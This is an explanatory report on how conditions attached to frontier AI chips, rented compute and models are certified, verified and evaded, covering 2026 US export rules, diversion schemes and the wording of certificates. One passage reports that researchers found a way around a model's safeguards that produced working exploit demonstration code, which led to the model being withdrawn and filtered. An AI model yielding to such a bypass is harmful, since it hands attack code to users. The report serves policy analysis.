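# Certifying conditions on access to frontier AI chips and models: how they are verified and how they are gamed

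## Conditional access to AI chips and models: the parties and the steps

Governments and AI companies increasingly attach conditions to advanced AI chips, rented computing power and the most capable AI models. For example, a chip may be exported on the condition that its buyer denies certain companies access to it, and a developer may offer a model only to customers it has vetted. Someone then has to sign a statement that the condition holds, and the signer often gains money or political credit by doing so, which raises the question of how far others can trust the statement. American law has long tied parts of foreign aid to similar certificates, but conditions on AI are unusually hard to verify because outsiders can hardly see who is using a processor on another continent, and the user can change overnight.

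An AI chip is a processor designed to do the many parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the usual unit of comparison. Cloud compute is processing power that a customer rents over a network from a data centre that houses such chips. Model weights are the numbers inside a model that are set by training. Anyone with the weights file and enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify change every few months.

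An access condition is a requirement that someone must meet before a recipient gets chips, computing power or a model, or for as long as the recipient has them. It holds back the release, which means shipping the chips, opening the cloud account or publishing the weights. A certificate is a signed official or corporate statement that the condition holds (not the cryptographic kind that computers exchange). Verification is the separate work of gathering evidence on whether the condition holds, and some people sign certificates without it. A certificate is false if the condition does not hold, whether the signer lied, stretched a definition or did not check.

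The United States sets most of the conditions on chips through export licences, which are government permissions to send a particular item to a particular recipient for a particular use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) report that the Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but they judge that even this sum would not fully close the gap in the bureau's resources.

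### What a supplier can take back

The harm from a false certificate depends on what anyone can still do after discovering it, and those options differ greatly between the kinds of access that now carry conditions.

A model that customers reach through its developer's own service is the easiest to withdraw, because the customers never hold the weights. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the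 controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

Withdrawal took hours at most, but it was crude. A developer that cannot tell which users are foreign cannot cut off only those users, nor could it honestly have certified that it had none. Withdrawal also cannot take back what users have already obtained. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers on a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. In one case, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), the technique produced working demonstration code for exploiting a software flaw, and anyone who saved such code would still have it after the model was switched off.

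The operator of a data centre can close the account of a customer renting computing power at any time, but the government cannot do so itself. Until November 2026 it was not settled whether BIS had authority over the rental at all. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale cites earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The rule that BIS issued that month gives data centres already serving restricted companies on a large scale 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because this threat concerns future shipments, an operator that already has all the American chips it wants has less to fear from it than one that is still building.

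Chips that have crossed a border are even harder to get back. Their holder can resell them, move them or build them into a larger cluster. Diversion occurs when the chips, or the computing power they supply, end up with a user, place or purpose that the authorisation does not cover. Avellar and Grunewald write that nobody can easily track or reclaim diverted computing power. American jurisdiction still applies to the chips abroad ("the law follows the goods", as US agencies put it), so BIS can fine a foreign reseller and the Justice Department can seek an extradition, but neither step returns the hardware.

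A physical off-switch would change this. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce an international AI agreement, points out that an operator can cut the power to every chip in a facility from a single point, but it assumes that inspectors already have continuing access to the building. The paper also catalogues proposals for kill switches and for firmware that ties a chip's operation to a licence. An exporter who ships to an ordinary commercial data centre cannot count on any of these.

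Downloadable weights are the extreme case, because anyone who downloads them once can copy them at almost no cost, and no authority can recall the copies. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added an export control on weights, but only for certain advanced closed-weight models. BIS never enforced the framework and rescinded it in November 2026. For openly published weights, any condition can be enforced only before release. Later monitoring may show that the certificate was false, but too late to repair anything.

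One of these kinds of access can also lead to another. Whoever has chips can rent out computing power, and whoever rents enough of it can train a model and copy out the weights before the operator closes the account. Ten thousand H100s running for 30 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed perform roughly 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (peak speed × utilisation × seconds × number of chips), which is enough to train a large language model from scratch. A certificate for a rental contract may therefore cover access that can't be fully revoked, because ending the contract doesn't recover weights the tenant has already copied.

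### Who takes part

A rule-maker sets the condition. A supplier has the chips, computing power or model, and a recipient wants them. A verifier gathers the evidence, and a certifier signs the certificate. Diversion would harm other people, such as the targets of a weapon or cyberattack that the restricted user develops. These people take no part in the procedure and may never learn of it.

In practice, one body fills several of these roles, which are separate on paper. BIS makes rules, grants licences, inspects and imposes penalties, and it describes its mission as advancing economic objectives as well as national security and foreign policy. Yet BIS (2026) announced its November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy. WilmerHale reads this wording as a sign of a split within the government over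 whether to issue the rule at all.

Suppliers also have two roles, selling the goods and checking the buyer. A chip exporter is expected to check who its customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods (a know-your-customer check). Avellar and Grunewald propose that the exporter then fill in a standard form confirming that it screened the customer against the government's lists, verified the owners and resolved any warning signs. The exporter that signs this form gets paid if the shipment goes ahead. They name independent auditors as an alternative for most checks, but BIS has no system for accrediting them, so for now the work is left to BIS, which is stretched, or to the seller.

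The data-centre operator has the most complicated position because it receives chips, supplies computing power and vets its own customers. The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China relies on the same arrangement. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the exporter must confirm that no banned user will get access, even remotely, while the buyer in China screens the people who will log in.

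Model developers are in a similar position. Before Fable 5 came back, Anthropic worked with the Commerce Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, and added a filter for the reported bypass. The published figure, that the filter blocked more than 99 per cent of test cases, comes from Anthropic itself.

An interested certifier is one that gains money, political advantage or diplomatic advantage from release. That interest does not make its certificate false, but it is hard to avoid because the parties that know the facts tend to be the ones with an interest. The operator has the billing records because it collects the rent, and the developer understands the safeguard because it built it. A certifier with no stake usually has to ask an interested party for the facts.

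### Ten thousand chips

Suppose a server manufacturer applies to BIS for a licence to ship 10,000 H100-class chips to a locally owned data centre in a third country (neither the United States nor a country under restriction). BIS is willing to grant the licence on the condition that the site provides restricted companies with no more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power, the figure in the November rule. TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of chip power that US export rules use. Restricted companies are those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

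The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates 12,000,000 TPP with about 750 H100 chips. That makes 16,000 TPP per chip and 160,000,000 for the whole shipment of 10,000, so restricted companies may use up to 7.5 per cent of the site's capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, the size above which satellites reliably detect a data centre. Satellites cannot show who is renting the chips, however, so they cannot reveal whether restricted companies are exceeding their limit.

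Several people could sign for parts of this, and they can see very different things.

| Statement | Possible signer | What the signer sees first-hand | Gain from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The listed chips left for the named site | Supplier | Its own sales and shipping records | The sale |
| The chips arrived and are running there | Operator | Its own racks, every day | Capacity to rent out |
| The chips were there on inspection day | BIS officer or auditor | Whatever the site shows on the day | None from the sale, unless the operator pays the auditor |
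| Restricted companies stay under the limit | Operator | Contracts, bills and usage logs, but not always who stands behind a customer | Rent |
| The operator vets its customers properly | Supplier | The files that the operator hands over | The sale |
| The host country acts against diversion | Host government | Customs data and company registers | Investment and good relations with Washington |
| The application satisfies the licence terms | BIS official | The application file | Whatever the administration gains from the deal |

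Malaysia provides an example for the host government's row. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. But only the operator can directly see whether the limit is being met. The supplier's assurance about this repeats what the operator told it, and the BIS official who signs relies on both.

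BIS first writes the condition into the licence terms. The supplier then gathers evidence: the operator's registration, owners and directors, the intended use of the chips, the site's address, and records of how the operator vets its own customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), if the operator cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead.

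In the next step, certification, the operator signs a statement of end use, the supplier submits the application with its own assurances, and an official approves it. In the release step that follows, the supplier files the shipment details electronically with the US government, the carrier issues a waybill, and the receiving warehouse logs the crates. All these papers concern the movement of crates. Pressure to sign builds up just before the crates leave, because until then a refusal delays or loses a sale for the supplier and has very little effect on anyone else.

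Monitoring starts once the chips are in place. An inspector can compare serial numbers with the export records, but US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had prepared for such a check. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, the scheme used non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers to stand in for machines already on their way to China, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection. Even without deception, an inspection would show only where the chips are. To learn who uses them, someone has to read the operator's logs repeatedly, since a site that met the condition in March can sign a new tenant in April. Under the November rule, the operator would then need new authorisation from BIS, and it would know this before BIS did.

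If BIS finds that restricted companies are using the equivalent of 3,000 chips, it can refuse the operator's next licence, impose a fine or add the company to the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. The operator may close the offending accounts to avoid these penalties. The 10,000 chips remain in the third country, and the tenants keep whatever they trained on them.

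## Which conditions can be certified

The limit in the running example combines two conditions, one on how much computing power the site supplies and one on who receives it. The operator can count its chips exactly but may be wrong about who its tenants are, so its signature is better evidence of the amount supplied than of the recipients' identities. Most conditions in force in 2026 also combine several parts, some far easier to check than others.

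### What conditions are about, and three tests for them

A condition on chips or computing power may concern where the chips are, who uses them, what they are used for, how many there are, how the sale affects the home market, how the recipient handles security, or how the recipient state behaves. Three tests show how far a certificate on such a condition can be relied on.

Whether a condition can be certified depends on three things. The first is whether someone who is neither buyer nor seller can observe it, such as an inspector with a right to visit the site and read ordinary business records. The second is whether it needs judgement. If two honest people could read the same records and disagree, a signer who gains from release can choose the convenient reading without lying. The third is whether it has to stay true after release. A signer can report facts about a finished shipment but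 can only make a promise about next year's tenants, without knowing whether it will hold.

| Subject | Typical condition | Can an outsider observe it? | Does it need judgement? | Must it stay true after release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | The chips stay at the named site | Yes, on a visit | Little | Yes |
| User | No tenant has a Chinese parent company | Partly, from company registers | Some, where control is unclear | Yes |
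| Use | The chips do no military work | Hardly | Much | Yes |
| Quantity | Exports stay below a set share | Yes, from sales records | Little, once the rule says what counts | Not for shipments, but yes for rented capacity |
| Home market | The sale delays no domestic order | Hardly | Much | Until the order is complete |
| Security practice | The buyer screens its users | The written procedure, yes; the daily practice, hardly | Some | Yes |
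| State conduct | The host government acts against diversion | Its laws and court cases, yes; its effort, hardly | Much | Yes |

The wording of a condition can make it easier or harder to certify. "The chips are at the named site on 1 March" takes one visit to check, while "the chips will remain at the named site" takes many. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required companies with its widest authorisation to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). An auditor could have checked that percentage against a company's asset register, provided the register was accurate.

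### The January 2026 rule on chips for China

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would deny any application to send China Nvidia's H200, which has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Applicants must supply a nine-part certification, and BIS says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy" of the relevant parts by any method it thinks fit.

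Laboratory testing does best on the three tests. Before each shipment, a laboratory picks a sample of the chips and confirms that their processing performance, memory and connection speeds do not exceed the figures in the application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, hold no stake in any party to the sale and gain nothing from the export except its fee. Another laboratory could repeat the measurement and should get the same result, which remains valid after the chips ship. But a laboratory can establish only what the chip is, for example an H200, and not who will log in to it in Shanghai.

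The requirement of adequate supply at home is much weaker. The exporter certifies that its sales to China will not delay any existing or new order from an American customer for any of its advanced chips, "taking into account normal lead times". The exporter's order book is private, although an American customer whose order is delayed might complain. A normal lead time is a matter of judgement, especially during a shortage, when nearly every buyer waits longer than it would like. Because the certification also covers new orders, the exporter is vouching for its ability to fill orders that have not yet been placed.

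The requirement on foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, is even harder to certify. The exporter must show that capacity which "would otherwise be used" for American customers will not go to the Chinese order, but no record exists of what a factory would otherwise have made. Morgan Lewis expects exporters to support the claim with production forecasts, figures on capacity use and written assurances from the foundry. Because the exporter writes the forecasts and the foundry is paid for the order, these documents are mainly evidence of what the interested parties intended. Assessing the condition requires judgement throughout, and the condition must hold until the last chip is made.

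BIS expected the rule to bring 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. That estimate may leave out the preparation needed to fill in the form, but it still seems too low when applicants have to provide evidence about the world's foundry capacity.

The know-your-customer requirement differs between the rule's introduction and its operative text. According to the introduction, the applicant certifies that the buyer "will employ rigorous" procedures against unauthorised remote access. In the operative text, the applicant "obtains a description" of those procedures and sends it to BIS. The existence of a description is easy to check before shipment and takes no judgement. Whether the procedures are rigorous, and whether staff still follow them a year later, is hard to observe, takes judgement and cannot be settled before shipment.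 An exporter could satisfy the operative text with a well-written description even if the buyer is careless.

Other parts of the certification do cover actual behaviour. The applicant certifies that banned parties will not have remote access, and lists any intended remote users located in, or with an ultimate parent in, eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant also verifies, "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary", that nobody will pass model weights trained on the chips to an undisclosed user without authorisation from BIS. A tenant can copy the weights without leaving any trace at the exporter, and the exporter may rely on the buyer's word that nobody will pass them on in this way.

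### What the 50 per cent cap counts

The cap limits exports to China and Macau to half the number of chips that American customers have received. If American customers have received 400,000 H200s, up to 200,000 may go to China and Macau, which is a third of the combined total of 600,000. Morgan Lewis describes the cap as keeping at least half of the supply in the United States, but it keeps at least two thirds there. A cap at half of the combined total would have allowed exports of 400,000.

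The result also moves with what the applicant counts as the American total, as these invented figures show.

| What counts | American total, in H200s | Cap for China and Macau |
|---|---|---|
| All H200s shipped to US customers since launch | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| The same, less 100,000 that the customers installed abroad | 300,000 | 150,000 |
| Only those shipped in the past 12 months | 40,000 | 20,000 |
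| All H200s since launch plus 100,000 of the newer B200s, converted by TPP | about 627,000 | about 314,000 |

The rule counts all shipments of the same product since its launch, but only those for use in the United States. Counting from launch favours older chips. The total stays high after American buyers have moved on to newer models, so an exporter could send 200,000 chips to China in a year when Americans bought 40,000. Excluding chips used abroad makes the limit stricter, and it requires the exporter to know where its American customers use the chips they buy.

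The cap can also be measured in either units or computing power. The introduction refers to "shipments of the product", while the operative text uses aggregate TPP. Both measures set the same limit if the chips are identical. But if a maker sold China a version with half the TPP, and BIS accepted it as the same product, a cap in units would allow 200,000 of them and a cap in TPP would allow 400,000.

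The rule is less clear about whose exports count. If two server makers each compared only their own exports with the national total, each could report 200,000 chips as within the cap, and 400,000 would leave the country. The rule's reference to aggregate exports suggests that BIS should add the two figures together, and only BIS sees both applications.

Even so, the cap passes the three tests better than anything else in the rule except the laboratory report. An auditor with the sales ledgers can check it, and two auditors should agree once the terms are settled. The total for American sales since launch can hardly fall, so an exporter that is within the cap on the day of shipment stays within it unless it ships more.

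### The November 2026 rule on remote access

In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned from chip sales to the services that foreign data centres provide with the chips. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence when the exporter has "knowledge" (a legal standard that includes awareness of a high probability) that a site gives restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP, the figure in the running example. The rule counts aggregate TPP, the sum of the ratings of all the chips in the group.

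National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the H100 at 15,832 TPP, so it takes 758 chips to exceed the limit. That is 7.6 per cent of the 10,000 chips in the running example (the 7.5 per cent given earlier comes from rounding the chip up to 16,000 TPP). It takes only 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or 223 of its B300s, to reach the limit. Five racks of 72 B200s are enough to exceed it, and an inspector could easily overlook five racks in a large hall.

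The limit is the same whatever the size of the site, so it is stricter for large sites than for small ones. It is less than 1 per cent of capacity at a site with 100,000 H100s, but a restricted company could rent all the chips at a site with 700. A control from 2023 covers some of the small sites. BIS now interprets it as applying to any data centre where a restricted company is the main remote user, with more than 50 per cent of the computing power. In the running example, that means more than 5,000 chips, far above the new limit. At sites with fewer than about 1,500 H100s, however, a restricted company would reach the 50 per cent threshold before the new limit.

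BIS says the 2023 control has always had this meaning. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS advises companies that read the control more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. If BIS is right, an operator could have stated in good faith in 2025 that it complied, and the statement would have been false under a reading BIS had not yet published.

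A limit in TPP also does not account for time. A restricted company that rents 757 H100s all year stays below the limit, while one that rents 2,000 for a single day exceeds it with less than 1 per cent as many chip-hours. For training a model, the accumulated hours matter as much as the number of chips. But an auditor can check a TPP limit against the number of chips each contract makes available, without metering anyone's work.

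The rule also leaves unclear whether an operator must count separate restricted customers together, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) observes. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rented 700 of the 10,000 chips in the running example, they would hold 70 per cent of the site. Each would be under the limit on its own, but together they would exceed it about nine times over. An operator that wants the rent therefore has a reason to count them separately.

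Linked data centres raise the same difficulty across several buildings. The rule adds up capacity at facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Two sites that each rent 400 H100s to a restricted company together exceed the limit only if they are linked in this way. The rule blocks the simplest way round the limit, which is to spread a tenant over several sites. But certifying compliance then requires a judgement about network design rather than a fact about one building, and an engineer can change the network after the certificate is signed.

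#### Whose computing power, and for what

A condition on users most often needs more than a contract when it concerns ownership. In September 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reported that TikTok's owner had reached the chips through a data centre in Norway. The operator was Nscale, a company based in the United Kingdom, and its customer was a Singapore company called Spring. Nscale's filings for an American stock listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. Two thousand B200s amount to 72,000,000 TPP, six times the limit that BIS set two months later.

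Checking a condition on location would have led to Norway, and checking one on the customer's address would have led to Singapore. The link to China appears only when Spring is traced to its ultimate parent. Spring also accounted for 73 per cent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Under the new rule, an operator in that position would be reporting on the ownership of the customer that provides most of its revenue.

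The rule expects suppliers to obtain the data centre's checks on "direct or indirect ownership or control". Holland & Knight reads this as requiring more than a shareholder lookup. Outsiders can often inspect share registers, but a loan or contract that appears in no register can also give someone control. Deciding when influence has become control takes judgement. Owners can also sell after the certificate is signed.

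The word "for" widens the condition further. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, it covers computing power supplied to an unrestricted customer that trains models for a restricted company, helps train them, or merely provides models to such a company. The operator would have to know who its customers' customers are, and many existing contracts give it no right to ask. The rule still does not cover data centres inside the United States because, as National Law Review points out, chips installed there have never been exported.

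Commercial recommender systems are exempt whatever their size. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) defines them as tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content to users. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new text, images or software, or that contain a model that does so. Anyone relying on the exemption must report the restricted company's name, the TPP supplied and the checks performed.

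This is a condition on use, and it is the weakest part of the rule by all three tests. The same chip can rank videos in the afternoon and train a language model at night, with no change to its serial number or the rental invoice. A video service that adds a feature for writing captions may lose the exemption, depending on whether the feature counts as a separate system. The word "exclusively" makes a violation easier to prove, since a single generative model is enough, but finding that model requires inspecting the tenant's software.

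#### Destinations, and duties after delivery

The rule's list of countries is much easier to apply, because the destination appears in the shipping papers. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence regardless of who will use them, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. According to National Law Review, recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports listing the parties, their parents, the product, its TPP and the quantity. If the site in the running example were in Malaysia and had an American owner, the supplier could ship the 10,000 chips without this licence, but the limit on restricted tenants would still apply.

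An operator whose new tenants take it over the limit needs fresh authorisation, because BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a new transfer even if the chips stay in the same rack. Whoever holds the chips at that point must get the licence, even if they took no part in the original export. A supplier that ships without a licence must tell the recipient about this duty and keep a record of doing so. The 90-day deadline for existing arrangements is 17 February 2027, but the rule does not define the "significant volume" of computing power that brings a site under the rule.

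On paper, the November rule closes a gap in earlier guidance. When the Commerce Department announced in mid-2026 that it would enforce licence requirements for Chinese-headquartered companies abroad, it did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

### Conditions on a state's conduct

The conditions so far apply to particular chips, companies or sites, but access can also be offered to a whole country in return for its behaviour. In Lawfare in 2024, Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", a framework in which the United States and its democratic allies would make three linked commitments. They would regulate frontier AI at home to reduce risks to public safety and global security, share the benefits of safe systems widely, especially with states that would otherwise miss out, and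 coordinate with one another. The framework is modelled on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which he used the American lead in nuclear technology to promote its peaceful uses while limiting its dangers.

A certificate for such an arrangement would have to state that a country regulates frontier AI adequately. An outsider can read the country's laws and count the regulator's staff, but can't verify whether the regulator would stop a dangerous project at a national champion until such a case arises. The regulator's willingness to act may also change with the next election.

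The AI Diffusion Rule quantified the reward for security commitments but required only that the commitments be "satisfactory". Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) reports that most countries would have had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, roughly 50,000 H100s. A country whose commitments to the US government met that standard could have received up to 100 per cent more.

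The United States went further in this direction in July 2026, when BIS allowed the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies to receive advanced chips without a licence. According to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), BIS's reasons included decades of cooperation against Iran, the Emirati role in the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began that February, and the Emirates' trade with the United States and investments there of over $1 trillion. These are reasons to favour an ally, but they do not show who will use the chips. Because the decision set no threshold, no later discovery about a data centre could prove it wrong.

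There is still a serious case for broad conditions, because recipients can satisfy the wording of narrow ones while defeating their purpose, for instance by keeping two sites unlinked or labelling a cluster as a recommender system. A government that wants to prevent diversion can act against schemes that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. It can also search warehouses, open company records and prosecute, which neither a supplier nor a foreign inspector can do. Some aims are also broad in themselves. O'Keefe is concerned with extreme risks from frontier AI, and a perfect count of chips would not show whether anyone supervises what companies train on them.

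Offering access may also secure cooperation that a list of prohibitions would not. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) notes that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, and credits AI with achieving what decades of diplomacy could not. The episode is evidence that states want what the framework offers, but joining is easier than complying, so it gives little indication of whether they will keep to unwelcome terms later.

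The main argument for narrow conditions is that someone can prove they have been broken. If restricted companies are using 3,000 chips at a site where the limit is 757, an official who wants to certify compliance has little room to interpret the limit as met. The remedy can also be narrow, because BIS can refuse one operator its next shipment without starting a dispute with the whole country. By contrast, officials have a reason not to check whether an ally has kept a broad promise, because finding that it hasn't damages the relationship the promise was meant to strengthen.

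The November rule uses both. It sets a numerical limit, and BIS says it will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. BIS does not say how much evasion a government must overlook, or for how long, to count as tolerating it.

One way to narrow that question is to ask a state for particular acts that outsiders can check, such as the disclosures in the Malaysian plan that The Vanguard USA reported. BIS could compare the disclosed chip imports with exporters' own reports and ask the government about any specific discrepancy, although a government could publish every figure and still never prosecute a smuggler.

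## What an official certificate asserts

Suppose that the 10,000 chips in the running example have been in use for a year and the supplier applies to send more to the same site. The operator, an auditor and several officials sign documents about it. BIS later discovers that restricted companies were using 3,000 of the chips on the day everyone signed, about four times the limit of 757. Most of the documents are still true, though all of them now look bad. Identifying exactly what is false helps show what each signer actually vouched for.

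### Papers that resemble certificates

| Document | Its content | What is false, given the 3,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | The site is within the limit | The statement itself |
| Verification record | Inspectors found 10,000 chips and read the March bills | Nothing, if they did so |
| Audit opinion | The operator vets its customers by the agreed procedure | Nothing, if it follows the procedure |
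| Licence | The supplier may ship | Nothing, because a permission is neither true nor false |
| Assurance | The operator has told the official in writing that it keeps to the limit | The operator's letter, but not the official's statement that the letter exists |
| Waiver | Release serves the national interest whether or not the condition holds | Nothing about the limit |
| Remote attestation | A particular chip sent this message and runs this software | Nothing, if the chip and its key are genuine |

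An inspector who counts every chip but never asks about the tenants has verified where the chips are, not who uses them. The inspector's record is accurate, but an official who relies on it to certify a limit on access has signed a false statement.

An audit opinion can mislead in a similar way. One of the audits that Avellar and Grunewald propose would confirm that an exporter had checked its customers in line with BIS guidance. That opinion would be correct even if the exporter had followed all the guidance but still missed a parent company hidden behind a nominee. Remote attestation, a signed message from the chip itself, is even narrower, because a genuine H100 running approved software sends the same message whoever is renting it.

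Assurances are the easiest to mistake for certificates because they often carry the same name. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*, BIS guidance of May 2025 advised exporters to obtain a written attestation that the end user was authorised to operate at its location and that the site had the infrastructure for the servers. Under the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, as JD Supra describes it, some exporters needed a "certification" in which the final recipient promised not to transfer the chips, or rent out access to them, beyond a list of allied destinations. A recipient who meant that promise when making it and later broke it would not have certified anything false. The exporter had to give BIS the certification before the first shipment only if the total exceeded 253,000,000 TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

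A waiver lets the government release something without claiming that the condition holds. The American law on aid to the Palestinian Authority, which governs part of the West Bank, distinguishes a waiver from a certification that the condition has been met. In the text reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Limitation on Assistance to the Palestinian Authority*, the President may waive the restriction for purposes such as the Palestinian president's office costs, border security and the courts. He must first consult Congress, justify the decision in writing and certify two other things: that the aid is in the national security interest, and that its recipient neither belongs to nor is under the effective control of Hamas or another foreign terrorist organisation.

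George W. Bush used this power on 1 June 2007, in a memorandum printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. His statement would have been false if any recipient of the money had been a Hamas member, but not if Hamas had controlled a ministry that received none of it. A waiver can therefore contain its own certificate about something other than the condition it waives.

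### Four ways to word the same condition

Even when a certificate is true, how much evidence an honest signer needs depends on its wording. The Palestinian aid law, section 2378b of Title 22, combines two very different wordings in one document. The President must determine that "no ministry, agency, or instrumentality of the Palestinian Authority is effectively controlled by Hamas". He must also determine that the Authority has made "demonstrable progress" towards five goals, including removing people with ties to terrorism from its security services and making its finances transparent.

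The sentence about ministries makes a factual claim. To sign it honestly, the President needs evidence about every ministry and agency, and a single counterexample would disprove it. The word "effectively" allows some leeway, and an exception for an Authority that has publicly acknowledged Israel's right to exist and keeps its earlier agreements allows more. Even with this leeway, the claim could be shown to be false.

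"Demonstrable progress" is a much easier standard to meet. If, hypothetically, the security services dismissed 20 of 1,000 officers with terrorist ties, a President could cite the dismissals as progress even though 980 remained. The law sets no baseline or required rate of progress. The test is whether the Authority "has made" progress, so a signer could argue that the same 20 dismissals support every later certificate. In the running example, an operator that cut the restricted companies from 3,000 chips to 2,500 would have made progress while still allowing them more than three times the limit.

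A later provision, section 2378c-1, shows the contrast again. For aid that directly benefits the Palestinian Authority, the Secretary of State must certify that the Authority and the Palestine Liberation Organization "are taking credible steps" to end violence against Israeli and American citizens, and that they "have terminated payments" for acts of terrorism to prisoners and to the families of dead attackers. One payment would disprove the second claim, whereas an attack would not disprove the first, since credible steps can fail. The Secretary could still make the second claim cover less by defining terrorism narrowly. Congress evidently anticipated this, because it requires the certificate to include the definition used.

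The third wording, "I have received credible assurances of X", describes what the signer has been told rather than X itself. To sign it, an official needs a letter and some reason to believe its author. If the operator writes that it keeps restricted companies under 757 chips, and the official has no particular reason to doubt this, the official can sign without seeing a bill. To prove the statement false, a critic would have to show that no letter arrived or that the official had good reason to disbelieve it. Evidence that restricted companies were using 3,000 chips would show that the operator had lied, but it would not prove either of those things.

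A signer may need no document to use the fourth wording, "I do not know of any breach". Whether the statement is honest depends on what the signer was aware of, which is why the legal meaning of knowledge matters so much in export control.

Real applications mix these forms. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026), an applicant seeking to sell H200-class chips to China must "certify" the American supply, "supply evidence" on the cap, "confirm" that no banned party will receive the chips, and submit only a description of the buyer's screening. An official who reports that the application is complete has vouched for all four, but not all equally strongly.

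Section 2378b calls for a certification that "contains a determination of the President". Read literally, the certification reports that the President reached a conclusion, and that report is true even if his conclusion is wrong. Critics can dispute the conclusion, but it is harder to accuse him of making a false statement.

### What counts as knowing

The export regulations define knowledge more broadly than everyday speech does, including both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur. Investigators may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or "willful avoidance of facts". According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, this standard has been in the regulations since 1996 and matches the one in American law against bribing foreign officials. The law firm Crowell & Moring says that, for AI chips, knowledge covers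 both "active and passive" forms.

In its guidance, BIS advises exporters to look first for red flags, meaning abnormal circumstances that suggest an improper user, use or destination. One of its examples is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. An exporter that finds a red flag has a duty to inquire, and then to judge whether the answers explain it. If it still has doubts, it should drop the sale or put the facts before BIS, for instance in a licence application. An exporter that goes ahead regardless risks a finding that it knew the user, use or destination was improper.

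Deliberate ignorance is no defence. BIS tells firms not to "self-blind", for example by instructing sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the product. Such a policy usually makes the penalty worse. BIS can also attribute an employee's knowledge to the firm, so a firm may be liable if a salesman hears over dinner that a Chinese company will rent the servers, even if he never tells the compliance department. The same standard applies after a resale. Avellar and Grunewald note that Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens to resold chips unless they have knowledge that the reseller intends to divert them.

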